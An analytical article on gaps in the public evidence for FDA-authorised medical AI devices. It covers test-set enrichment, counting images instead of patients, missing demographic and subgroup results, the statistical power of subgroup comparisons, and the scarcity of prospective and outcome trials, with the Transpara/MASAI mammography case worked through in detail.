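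A measured 20% then corresponds to a true share of about 7%, and a measured 50% to about 47%. So the model's false positives probably account for most of the starting figure but not for the rise. The correction assumes that the model was equally accurate on old and new summaries, an assumption Li and colleagues left for later work to check. It also doesn't show whether more companies now test at several sites or more simply mention it.

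### Twenty-four devices for dementia

Averages over the whole FDA list mix scanners with diagnostic programs, so an audit of devices with similar purposes can be easier to interpret. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, examined 24 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2024, most of which measure the volume of brain structures on MRI scans. The team looked for data in journal articles as well as in the FDA's summaries.

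HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* reports finding nothing about the training or validation data for 12 of the 24 devices in either FDA summaries or journal articles. FDA summaries described validation data for only two devices, and neither gave the patients' ages. Journal articles described validation data for ten devices. Eight of them gave the patients' ages and seven gave their sex. None of the ten gave race or ethnicity, though one of the two FDA summaries did.

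Brains shrink with age, even in healthy people. A program that flags a small hippocampus (a structure important for memory) may therefore look very accurate if the ill patients in the test were 80 and the healthy ones 60, even if it is mostly detecting age.

The FDA summaries described training data for ten devices but validation data for only two, which is odd for documents meant to support authorisation. The gap may partly reflect how the team defined validation data. Carey, in *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*, describes the two as having *external* validation data, so the team may not have counted tests on patients from the training hospitals. The team also considered only the first clearance of each device. Reporting has improved, so a buyer looking at a recent version may find more data than these counts suggest.

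### Test sets with extra ill patients

The Korean study of bleeding inside the skull tested its program on scans from 296 patients, 146 of whom (49%) had a bleed. Few hospitals would see a share close to that, so the positive predictive value from this enriched set would not apply at most hospitals.

To plan the study, the researchers used the program's results from internal validation, a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 96.0%. With those two figures held constant, this is what would happen to 10,000 patients at different levels of prevalence:

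| Patients with a bleed | Bleeds flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,930 (49.3%, as in the study) | 4,856 | 203 | 96% |
| 500 (5%) | 493 | 380 | 56% |
| 200 (2%) | 197 | 392 | 33% |

If a doctor read in a summary that 96% of flags are correct, but worked where 2% of scans show a bleed, two in three of the flags the doctor trusted would be wrong. The doctor could calculate the right figure from the sensitivity, the specificity and the local prevalence, but not if the company gave only the predictive value and left out how many patients in the test had a bleed.

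Adding extra diseased cases to a test set can leave sensitivity and specificity intact, as Petrick and colleagues explain, but selecting cases by the program's own output distorts them. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a check, at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, of a tool made by Aidoc. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons, and it flagged 93 of 5,042 scans. Because radiologists were in short supply, they reviewed all 93 flagged scans but only 107 of the other 4,949, chosen at random.

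Suppose the radiologists had confirmed 80 of the 93 flags and found one missed clot among the 107 unflagged scans. (These results are invented, but the design is real.) In the 200 reviewed scans, the tool would have caught 80 of 81 clots, a sensitivity of 99%. But each of the 107 scans represents about 46 unflagged scans, so one miss suggests about 46 misses. The sensitivity across the full set would be about 80 out of 126, or 63%. The predictive value of a flag would still be accurate, because the radiologists had reviewed every flagged scan.

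The study also calculated results for all 5,042 scans, assuming that the unflagged scans nobody reviewed were clear. In the invented example, that assumption would have kept the sensitivity at 99%. A summary reporting 99% sensitivity on 5,042 scans would look impressive, and a reader would need the details of the reference standard to see the problem.

### Many images from few patients

A sample size can also mislead because companies and researchers count different things. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers published tests of eye-imaging products on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States. The reviewers could not summarise the sizes of the 192 datasets, because some studies counted patients and others counted visits, eyes or images.

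The Korean test set shows how much the unit matters. It had 12,663 CT slices, or about 43 for each of its 296 patients. Slices from one patient resemble each other, so 43 of them provide much less information than slices from 43 different people. A common approximation is:

effective number of images = number of images ÷ [1 + (images per patient − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar the program's results are within one patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). The set contained 2,508 slices with bleeding, from 146 patients. These slices would provide as much information as about 276 independent slices if ρ were 0.5, or 146 if ρ were 1. For a sensitivity of 98.5%, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point with 2,508 independent slices and about two points with 146.

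Specificity can drop more when the unit changes from slices to patients. Suppose a program wrongly flags 4% of healthy slices, and its errors are independent. A healthy patient with 43 slices would then have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.96^43). Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, which lowers that chance, but 96% specificity per slice could still mean false alarms for a large share of healthy patients. The Korean researchers gave both the slice and patient counts, but a reader couldn't see the difference from a summary that mentioned only "12,663 images".

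### Test data from the training hospitals

A company might call its test set "independent" because it contains different images, different patients, patients from a later period, or patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. These levels of separation differ greatly, and only the last two count as external validation. The Korean researchers separated their test set from the development data by both time and patient, which is better than a random split, but the test patients could still have come from the same hospitals.

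Readers also can't tell from the number of sites whether the test data were independent of the training data. A company could test at four hospitals that had all supplied training data and truthfully report a multi-site test. So the rise in multi-site tests that Li's team found is not necessarily a rise in external ones. Among the dementia devices, only two of 24 FDA summaries had external validation data. That sample is small and specialised, but it is more direct evidence about independence than the number of sites.

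In the eye-imaging review, 87 of the 192 datasets (45%) came from publicly available collections, and one collection, Messidor, appeared eight times, counting its successor. Public test sets make products easier to compare, but any developer can also train or tune a program on them, so a reader needs the company's assurance that it did not.

### Devices that may not need patient demographics

A manufacturer might reply that patient demographics are irrelevant to its product, just as sensitivity can be irrelevant to a scanner. Software that removes noise from a scan is naturally tested for sharpness, noise and measurement accuracy, and some of these tests need no patients. The race of the people scanned may have no plausible effect on the result.

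This could apply to a large part of the FDA's list. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 952 devices, of which 268 had product codes for radiological image processing, 73 for X-ray tomography and 54 for a type of ultrasound imaging. Together these are 395 devices, or 41%. The categories are broad and surely include some products for which demographics do matter, so 41% is a generous estimate of how many could be excused.

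If the same share of the 168 devices from 2024 needed no demographics, and the makers of the exempt devices had reported none, about 98 devices would remain. The share reporting sex would rise from 43.5% to 74%, but the share reporting race or ethnicity would rise only from 15.5% to 27%. So the reply might explain most of the gap in reporting on sex, but it can't explain most of the gap on race or ethnicity.

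The excuse about image processing is also weaker for age and body size than for race. Small children and very large adults produce different images from the average patient, and a program trained to clean up adult scans could blur or distort details in a child's. Of the 102 devices with all-ages or generic adult-and-child labels, 93 were in radiology, where this excuse would come up most often.

Carey reports that Krista Chen, in her conference talk on the dementia devices, conceded that "truly representative datasets may be an impractical goal" but still considered it essential to know what the datasets contain. Her team found incomplete reporting on disease status, age, sex, race and ethnicity for 23 of the 24 devices, with no justification for any of them. If a characteristic doesn't affect how a device performs, the maker could explain why in a sentence.

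## Subgroup results: for whom the device works less well

Subgroup results give a device's performance separately for different parts of the test population, such as a sensitivity of 91% in men and 84% in women. A company can also report results by hospital, scanner brand or stage of disease. A summary may state that 14% of the test patients were Black without giving the device's performance for them. The device could have found the disease in 95% of the Black patients who had it, or in 60%.

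A good overall result guarantees little for a small group. In the worst case, all of a program's misses fall in one group, so:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (group's share of the ill patients)

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program with an average sensitivity of 84% in published studies. On average, 47% of the patients were women. If women were also 47% of the ill patients, the sensitivity for them could be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the ill patients, it could be zero. A real program is very unlikely to make all its errors in one group, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

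### How often companies publish subgroup results

Lin and colleagues found performance reported separately by group in 60 of 691 FDA summaries (8.7%). Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share rose from 2.5% for older devices (11 of 437) to 19.3% for newer ones (49 of 254), but about four in five of the newer summaries still had no subgroup results.

Two other audits give higher figures because they used looser criteria. Salih and colleagues found that fairness evidence rose from 12.8% to 33.5% of the summaries they kept. The rise is probably real, because most of this evidence consisted of subgroup comparisons. But they also counted steps to reduce bias, so the share of all 2025 summaries with subgroup results must be below 33.5%.

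In the audit by Windecker and colleagues, 28.7% of the clinical studies had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Their methods suggest that reporting baseline demographics was enough for a study to count, so some of these summaries may include participants' sex but not how the device performed for men and women separately.

Most journal articles lack subgroup results too. Walston's team collected 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. In 77 of them (14%), the researchers gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's performance on that group. In another six, they gave only the performance. The 77 studies covered only 52 of the 252 products.

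| Grouping | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with patient numbers and performance by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 79 of 545 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 8 (1.5%) |

(The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast or prostate, where a comparison by sex does not apply.)

Most researchers therefore knew how many men and women they had tested, and could have calculated results for each sex with little extra work. Most studies lacked even a count of patients by race.

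Walston and colleagues conclude that subgroup reporting in journals has not become more common, but their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a substantial rise. The odds ratio per year was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.13. Over ten years, the odds would more than triple at the top of that range and fall by about a third at the bottom.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 products approved in Japan. Three manufacturers gave results by scanner brand.

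### Five out of six

Suppose a company tests a program on 300 patients, the median in Lin's audit, and 60 of them have the disease. Thirty of the patients belong to a minority group, and six of those 30 have the disease. The program finds 54 of the 60 cases, an overall sensitivity of 90%. It finds 49 of the 54 cases in the majority (91%) and five of the six cases in the minority (83%).

Detecting five of six cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The program could be slightly better in the minority group than in the majority, or it could miss more than half of that group's cases. One more detected case would have raised the result to 100%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 67%.

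The interval narrows slowly as the group grows. This is what happens if the sensitivity in the group stays at 83%:

| Ill patients in the group | Found | 95% confidence interval | Total test set needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 44% to 97% | 300 |
| 30 | 25 | 66% to 93% | 1,500 |
| 120 | 100 | 76% to 89% | 6,000 |
| 600 | 500 | 80% to 86% | 30,000 |

With the original 300 patients, the company could truthfully write that it found "no significant difference" between the groups. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would give a significant result at the usual 5% level only if the program missed at least three of the six minority cases. If the true sensitivity in the minority were only 70%, the chance of that would be 26%, so the company would find no significant difference about three times in four, despite a gap of some 20 points.

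Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. This study would reach 80% only if the true sensitivity in the minority were about 41% or lower.

For larger groups, a reader can estimate the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √[s₁(1 − s₁) ÷ n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂) ÷ n₂]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the true sensitivities in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ill patients in each. To detect a difference between 90% in the majority and 80% in the minority, the company would need about 133 ill minority patients. With the same prevalence and mix of patients, the test set would need nearly 6,700 patients, more than 20 times the median.

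Even comparisons between men and women, who are usually both well represented, can include too few patients. Walston's team examined 21 datasets used to test programs that detect tuberculosis. The team calculated that researchers would need at least 139 infected patients of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, and concluded that 14 of the datasets were probably too small. That standard is lenient, because by the formula above, researchers with 139 infected patients of each sex could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more.

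Minority groups can be so small that the results for them are almost uninformative. For the heart ultrasound models in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence intervals for balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) were about 21 percentage points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for other groups, where 100 points covers every possible value. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), on software that detects blood clots in the lungs, reports broadly consistent performance by age and sex. The intervals for racial and ethnic minorities were again too wide for firm conclusions, even at a large academic centre.

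Subgroup results can be precise when the test set is large. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports counts, prevalence and intervals for every group in a test set of 45,878. The area under the curve for Black patients was 0.802, with an interval from 0.791 to 0.812.

### What the FDA asks for

In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to plan their subgroup analyses before the study. The analyses should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, and the user's skill level where relevant. A company without demographic data should explain why it has none and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

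The FDA does not expect every subgroup to be large. If a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, for example that the device detects 85% of cases in women over 75, it needs enough of these patients for a statistically significant result. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", so that the results have meaning and context. The FDA doesn't specify a number, and it accepts that many subgroup results in a submission may be underpowered.

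The draft's list of contents for the public summary includes the demographic characteristics of the training and validation data but not performance by subgroup, although the fictitious summary in an appendix has subgroup tables. A company could follow the list and publish no subgroup results, even if FDA reviewers had seen a full set.

### Whether to publish results from small groups

A company might reasonably object to publishing a sensitivity based on six patients, because a buyer could mistake a chance result for a defect or for proof that the device is fair. Comparing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

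For these reasons, conclusions shouldn't be drawn from small groups, but the numbers should still be published. A reader can see that "5 of 6" proves little, whereas "83%" alone is misleading. Small results can also be combined. If ten comparable studies of the same product each found five of six cases, the pooled result would be 50 of 60, with an interval from about 72% to 91%. Walston and colleagues want researchers to report subgroups partly to make such pooling possible. Pooling would work only if researchers published unfavourable results as readily as favourable ones.

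How a company words an inconclusive result also matters. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested a statistical method on data with a known gap of 0.15 between groups, and the method certified the gap in about 9% of runs with a subgroup size of 5 and about 95% with a subgroup size of 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw differences, confidence intervals, subgroup counts and smallest detectable effect, and describing a group without a certified gap as "unresolved". This seems right to me as a rule for summaries too, because "no significant difference" sounds like a finding, but with six ill patients it mostly reflects the study's small size.

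### When a gap by race comes from the scanner

Suppose a program finds the disease in 93% of ill white patients but only 79% of ill Black patients, and the company breaks down the results by scanner:

| | Newer scanner | Older scanner | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill white patients found | 342 of 360 (95%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
| Ill Black patients found | 19 of 20 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |

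On each scanner, the program does equally well for both groups. The 14-point gap exists because most of the Black patients had their scans on the older machine, where the program does worse for everyone. Weighting the results as if both groups had used the scanners equally often gives 85% for each group.

The adjustment helps locate the fault, but the program still misses 21% of ill Black patients and 7% of ill white patients. The company would need to improve its results on older scanners or warn hospitals that use them. The evidence that the program works equally well for both groups on the newer scanner is also limited, because it includes only 20 ill Black patients. The program detected 19 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99% for the detection rate.

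Differences between sites and scanners can be large enough to produce such a gap. In one dataset used in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), sensitivity differed by 14 points between two sites. The brain-scan model in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) performed fairly evenly by age, sex and race, but its performance varied mainly between scanners on two types of MRI scan. One of the Japanese products found 65% of lung nodules on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment.

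*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken affects a model's ability to recognise the patient's race, and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely classing a patient as healthy, which can leave an ill person untreated.

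Performance can differ between groups even when the equipment is identical and the model is as good as the data allow. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when the best possible model would perform equally across groups. In the simple cases they studied, they could expect equal sensitivity and specificity only when the disease was more common in one group but looked the same in both, and the model did not use group membership.

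The heart-tracing study shows how age can complicate the comparison. The area under the curve fell from 0.773 in patients under 65 to 0.732 in those aged 80 or over, while prevalence rose from 32% to 70%. The area may have fallen because older people without the disease have tracings that look more like those of ill people. All three age groups also had a lower area than either men or women as a whole, probably because mixed-age groups include easy comparisons, such as an ill 85-year-old with a healthy 30-year-old. Separating patients by age removes these comparisons.

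Equal results across subgroups can also mislead. Suppose doctors miss a disease more often in women, and a company uses their diagnoses as its reference standard. A program that misses the disease in the same women would score equally well for both sexes. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such an error from the data without knowing how the bias arose.

### Overlapping groups

Separate tables for sex and age can hide a problem that affects only some combinations of the two. Suppose there are 100 ill patients in each of four groups, and the program finds 98 of the younger men, 82 of the younger women, 82 of the older men and 98 of the older women. The sensitivity is then 90% for men, women, younger patients and older patients. Neither table would show a gap, although the program misses nine times as many cases in two of the groups as in the other two.

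*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a computer search for combinations of patient traits for which a model works less well. One group it found was men with a high body mass index. For them, the model's accuracy was 89%, but its sensitivity was only 10%, give or take 10 points. Most patients in the group were presumably healthy, so the model could be right about nearly all of them while missing most of the ill ones. If a company published only the accuracy, the model would appear to work well for this group.

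Dividing patients by more characteristics makes each group smaller. Two sexes, three age bands, six racial groups and four scanner brands give 144 combinations, more than twice the number of ill patients in the 300-patient example. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, had far more data, but half of its 78 subgroups had about 300 patients or fewer. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Even with 500 patients in each group, the estimated chance of detecting a real five-point gap on its fairness measure was only 9%.

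Companies could choose a few combinations in advance where there is a medical or technical reason to expect worse performance, and recruit extra patients for those. Testing every combination wouldn't solve the problem, because most groups would be too small and some would show large gaps by chance. When a group is too small for any statistical test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends other kinds of evidence, including which features the model uses and how group membership could affect the outcome.

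## Prospective evidence and patient outcomes

Even precise results for every subgroup would not show whether patients do better when their doctors use the device. "Clinical validation" can refer to at least five kinds of evidence, most of which cannot show this. One example is Transpara, a program by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which researchers have tested in several of these ways.

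### Five kinds of clinical validation

In a retrospective accuracy study, researchers run the software on existing images and compare its output with the known diagnoses. ScreenPoint tested Transpara 1.7.0 on 1,240 exams with cancer and 7,882 without, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.0*. On two-dimensional mammograms, the area under the curve was 0.949, compared with 0.929 for the previous version. Companies can do such studies quickly and test two versions on the same images. But no radiologist took part in ScreenPoint's study, so it cannot show whether radiologists would ignore the program's marks or trust them too much.

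A reader study measures how doctors perform with the software, usually on stored cases. According to Innolitics' *K193229*, 18 radiologists read 240 exams for the clearance of Transpara 1.6.0, and their average area under the curve rose from 0.833 to 0.863 with the software. But the readers' decisions do not affect patients, and readers may behave differently in a busy clinic. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, readers could choose when to reveal the software's results. An average can also hide differences between doctors. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) cites research on chest X-rays in which weaker readers did not necessarily improve with AI.

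In a prospective accuracy study, researchers plan the study before collecting the data. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* enrolled women consecutively at six German screening sites, and the only inclusion criterion was eligibility for screening. Such a study captures the disease at its natural frequency and includes awkward cases that someone assembling a test set might leave out. It can also expose practical faults. A Duke University team had cardiologists use an algorithm for detecting worsening heart failure and learned that its interface needed improvement, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Without a comparison group, however, researchers can't tell whether the device improved patients' outcomes.

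A randomised trial provides that comparison by assigning patients to the two kinds of care by chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI helped them find suspicious areas.

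A study of patient outcomes measures what happens to patients, such as death, serious illness or loss of function, and can use any of several designs. Many randomised trials measure only accuracy. An outcome study without randomisation can mislead if, for example, the hospitals that bought the device already had healthier patients.

### Finding more cancers and improving outcomes

The MASAI results show why better detection doesn't automatically mean better outcomes. The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It did so, since the upper confidence limit was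 18% higher, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial's sensitivity figures can be reproduced, within rounding, from these rates:

- with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
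- without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case earlier treatment probably helped. Some may instead be cancers that would never have made the woman ill, in which case treatment could only harm her. The panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but both kinds of cancer raise the measured sensitivity, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell them apart.

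### How often summaries report prospective evidence

In the oldest of these audits, Wu and colleagues found prospective evidence for four of 130 devices, none of them among the 54 that the team rated as high-risk. (The rating was the team's own, based on an FDA proposal, and does not correspond to class III.) Later audits found somewhat more prospective evidence:

| Audit | Devices | Prospective evidence | Randomised trial |
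|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 4 (3%) | not given |
| Chouffani El Fassi's team | 521 | 148 (28%) | 22 (4.2%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 (8%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (6%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 (radiology only) | 33 (5%) | not given |

The 28% comes from the *Nature Medicine* analysis, which defined prospective studies broadly. Its first author, Chouffani El Fassi, told MedTech Dive that if a doctor used an AI-equipped ultrasound probe on a patient and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, his team would count that as a prospective study. A company can learn something about its product from such a study, but the rating provides little evidence of its accuracy.

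Lin and colleagues found that 305 of 691 summaries gave the timing of data collection relative to the study. Forty-nine of these described prospective data and four described both prospective and retrospective data. Together, these 53 make up 17% of the summaries that gave the timing and 8% of all summaries. The true share for all devices is probably closer to 8%, because a prospective study is a selling point and companies are probably more likely to report the timing when they have done one. The summary for Transpara 1.7.0, for instance, doesn't give the timing for its test images; Innolitics inferred from the description that the study was retrospective.

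The percentages from Windecker and colleagues depend even more on the denominator. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 193 had a retrospective study, 41 a prospective study without randomisation, and 12 a randomised study. The summaries did not give the design for the other 259. The 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study make up 22% of those with a known study design, 10% of those with a reported clinical study, and 6% of all devices.

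Prospective data don't always come from ordinary patients. Li and colleagues mention one device that its maker tested prospectively on contrived samples. Sivakumar's team found that only 15 of the 33 radiology devices with prospective testing also had what the team classed as clinical testing.

Unlike reporting of multi-site tests and subgroups, reporting of prospective evidence has not risen. Lin's team found no difference between older and newer devices in the balance of prospective and retrospective data. In the summaries that Li's team processed with GPT-4.1, the share with a prospective evaluation stayed at around 10%. Correcting for the model's errors gives about 8% or 14%, depending on which of the team's two hand-labelled samples is used to estimate the error rates. Li's team suggests that the share may be flat because the FDA requires prospective studies mainly for certain device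 classes or regulatory routes.

### Thirty-four registered trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, instead of relying on descriptions in summaries. Of the 1,357 devices authorised up to December 5, 2025, they linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had results posted in the registry, 12 had a journal publication, and three had been evaluated for patient outcomes.

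| Feature of the trials | Number out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 participants | 9 |
| 100 to 500 participants | 16 |
| More than 500 participants | 9 |
| Main endpoint: accuracy or another surrogate | 28 |
| Main endpoint: a process, such as workflow | 3 |
| Main endpoint: patient outcome | 3 |
| Any subgroup analysis | 9 |
| Sponsored by industry | 32 |

A surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. Most of the trials tested a device for diagnosis (20) or screening (7), and only three concerned treatment. Twenty-three of the trials took place entirely in the United States.

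Five trials had subgroup results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Few trials had posted or published any results, so many of the others may have had none to break down. Nearly all the trials excluded children. Some, particularly in neurology, excluded people who did not speak English or had a mental impairment.

One of the researchers told AuntMinnie that 42% of the cardiovascular trials and a third of the radiology trials had excluded pregnant women. These percentages can seem more reliable than they are, because they represent only five of 12 cardiovascular trials and one of three radiology trials.

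It is also unclear whether all three outcome trials have produced findings, because the team included trials without results. A registered plan to measure deaths could therefore have counted as an outcome trial. The team classified each trial by its primary endpoint, so a trial that measured deaths only as a secondary endpoint would not have counted.

Lin's team also found three devices with reported patient outcomes, but this does not confirm Abulibdeh's count of three. Lin's team read FDA summaries for devices cleared up to July 2023 and counted outcomes "such as vital signs and overall survival". Abulibdeh's team used trial records, covered nearly twice as many devices, and excluded physiological measurements with no link to a clinical outcome. A trial that measured blood pressure could therefore count under Lin's definition but not Abulibdeh's. Lin's article also reports 33 devices with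 "clinical outcomes", 28 of them newer, but that category includes efficiency and cost, so not all 33 necessarily have evidence on patients' health.

### Why the count missed MASAI

Abulibdeh's team collected trial numbers from the FDA's pages and ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical articles, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Both methods could miss the same trial. MASAI is a good test of this because it is a large, registered and well-known trial.

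The MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to the German screening study. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* confirms that this version has FDA clearance, but its page in the FDA's database, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021), lists no trial number. The PubMed search would probably have missed the trial too, because the abstract with MASAI's final results mentions neither Transpara nor ScreenPoint and contains none of the outcome terms that Abulibdeh's team lists.

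The team's own results also indicate that it missed the MASAI trial. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and the results include no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States. MASAI is therefore not among the 34 trials, unless it is the one whose location is unknown, even though the article cites its interim results in the introduction.

Including MASAI would raise the number of radiology devices with a trial from three to at least four. It is debatable whether it would also raise the number with patient outcomes. An interval cancer is a serious illness, but the MASAI team used the interval cancer rate mainly to judge how well screening detects cancer, and called the study a "screening-accuracy trial".

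So 34 and three are minimum counts, and one missed trial isn't enough to estimate how far they fall short. If the method missed such a prominent trial, it probably missed some obscure ones too. Still, even if ten times as many devices had outcome trials, that would be only 30 of 1,357, or about 2%.

The FDA cleared another Transpara submission in August 2026, more than six months after MASAI's final results came out. The agency's page for that submission, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), has no trial number either.

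The trial may also be less relevant to American hospitals than it looks. The summary the FDA (2024) released for Transpara 2.1.0 describes the product as an aid that radiologists use while reading a mammogram, "not intended to replace" their own review. In MASAI, the AI also determined which mammograms a second radiologist would read. That difference may be one reason the summary doesn't mention MASAI, even though the trial's interim results had appeared in 2023.

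### The case against requiring outcome trials

The 510(k) route does not normally require an outcome trial, whether or not a device uses AI. Chouffani El Fassi acknowledges that many of the devices without validation data "legally did not need" it. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so we can't tell from their count whether AI devices have weaker evidence than other products.

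There are also good practical reasons not to demand an outcome trial for every device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critical article on medical AI, accepts that the evidence required for medical software should be proportionate to its risks. Software that measures an organ's volume faster, for a doctor who can check the outline, is unlikely to change how long patients live. When a treatment is already known to work, showing that a device finds more of the patients who need it can be good evidence of benefit, if the additional patients have the same kind of disease as those in the treatment trials.

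Outcome trials can also be enormous. Suppose AI really does reduce interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, as the MASAI estimates suggest. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level:

women needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The trial would need about 590,000 women per group, or nearly 1.2 million in total, which is 11 times the size of MASAI. A trial that measured breast cancer deaths would have to be even larger or last much longer.

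Abulibdeh and colleagues propose post-clearance outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. At the rates in the MASAI trial, about three of 2,000 women would develop interval cancers, far too few to compare the groups. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 15% among severely ill patients takes about 1,800 patients, so 2,000 would be enough. A single minimum for all devices therefore makes little sense.

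The product may also change before a long trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported final results in January 2026. Transpara 2.1, which has a changed algorithm, had been available for clinical use since December 2024, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The argument that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes is weaker, because companies seldom report having tested whether doctors do. Sivakumar's team found testing with a human in the loop for only 56 of 717 radiology devices (8%). Li's team found it in 27% of summaries across all specialties, but its broad definition included checks of how much measurements varied between operators. Some companies may have run reader studies without reporting them. The argument assumes that doctors work better with the device, but a hospital usually can't tell from the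 public documents whether they do.

### Evidence passed from predicate to predicate

A company may not need a new reader study if its predicate already had one. The filings for Transpara show how this works:

| Version | FDA decision | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.0 | March 2020 | Reader study with 18 radiologists; standalone test |
| 1.7.0 | June 2021 | Standalone test on 9,122 exams |
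| 1.7.2 | August 2022 | Standalone test on 10,690 exams |
| 2.1.0 | November 2024 | Standalone test on 10,207 exams |

(The figures for version 1.7.2 come from Innolitics' *K221347*.) The evidence in these filings on how Transpara affects radiologists therefore comes from 2020, and ScreenPoint has changed the algorithm at least twice since then. ScreenPoint reports that both 1.7.0 and 2.1.0 detected cancer at least as well as the versions they replaced, so it would be surprising if radiologists now did worse with the program. But the summary for 2.1.0 gives no accuracy figures for its predicate, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

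Small losses in sensitivity could also add up along a chain of predicates. If the FDA accepted each new version as long as its sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five clearances. Transpara shows no sign of such a decline, but a reader of a single summary could easily miss one in another product.

The gap is wider when the chain of predecessors starts with a product that had little clinical evidence or no AI. Lin and colleagues warn that risks may build up over generations of devices. They cite research that traced about a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) to predecessors without AI. An old reader study of such a predecessor can't show how doctors respond to AI. Windecker and colleagues note that FDA rules also allow companies to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

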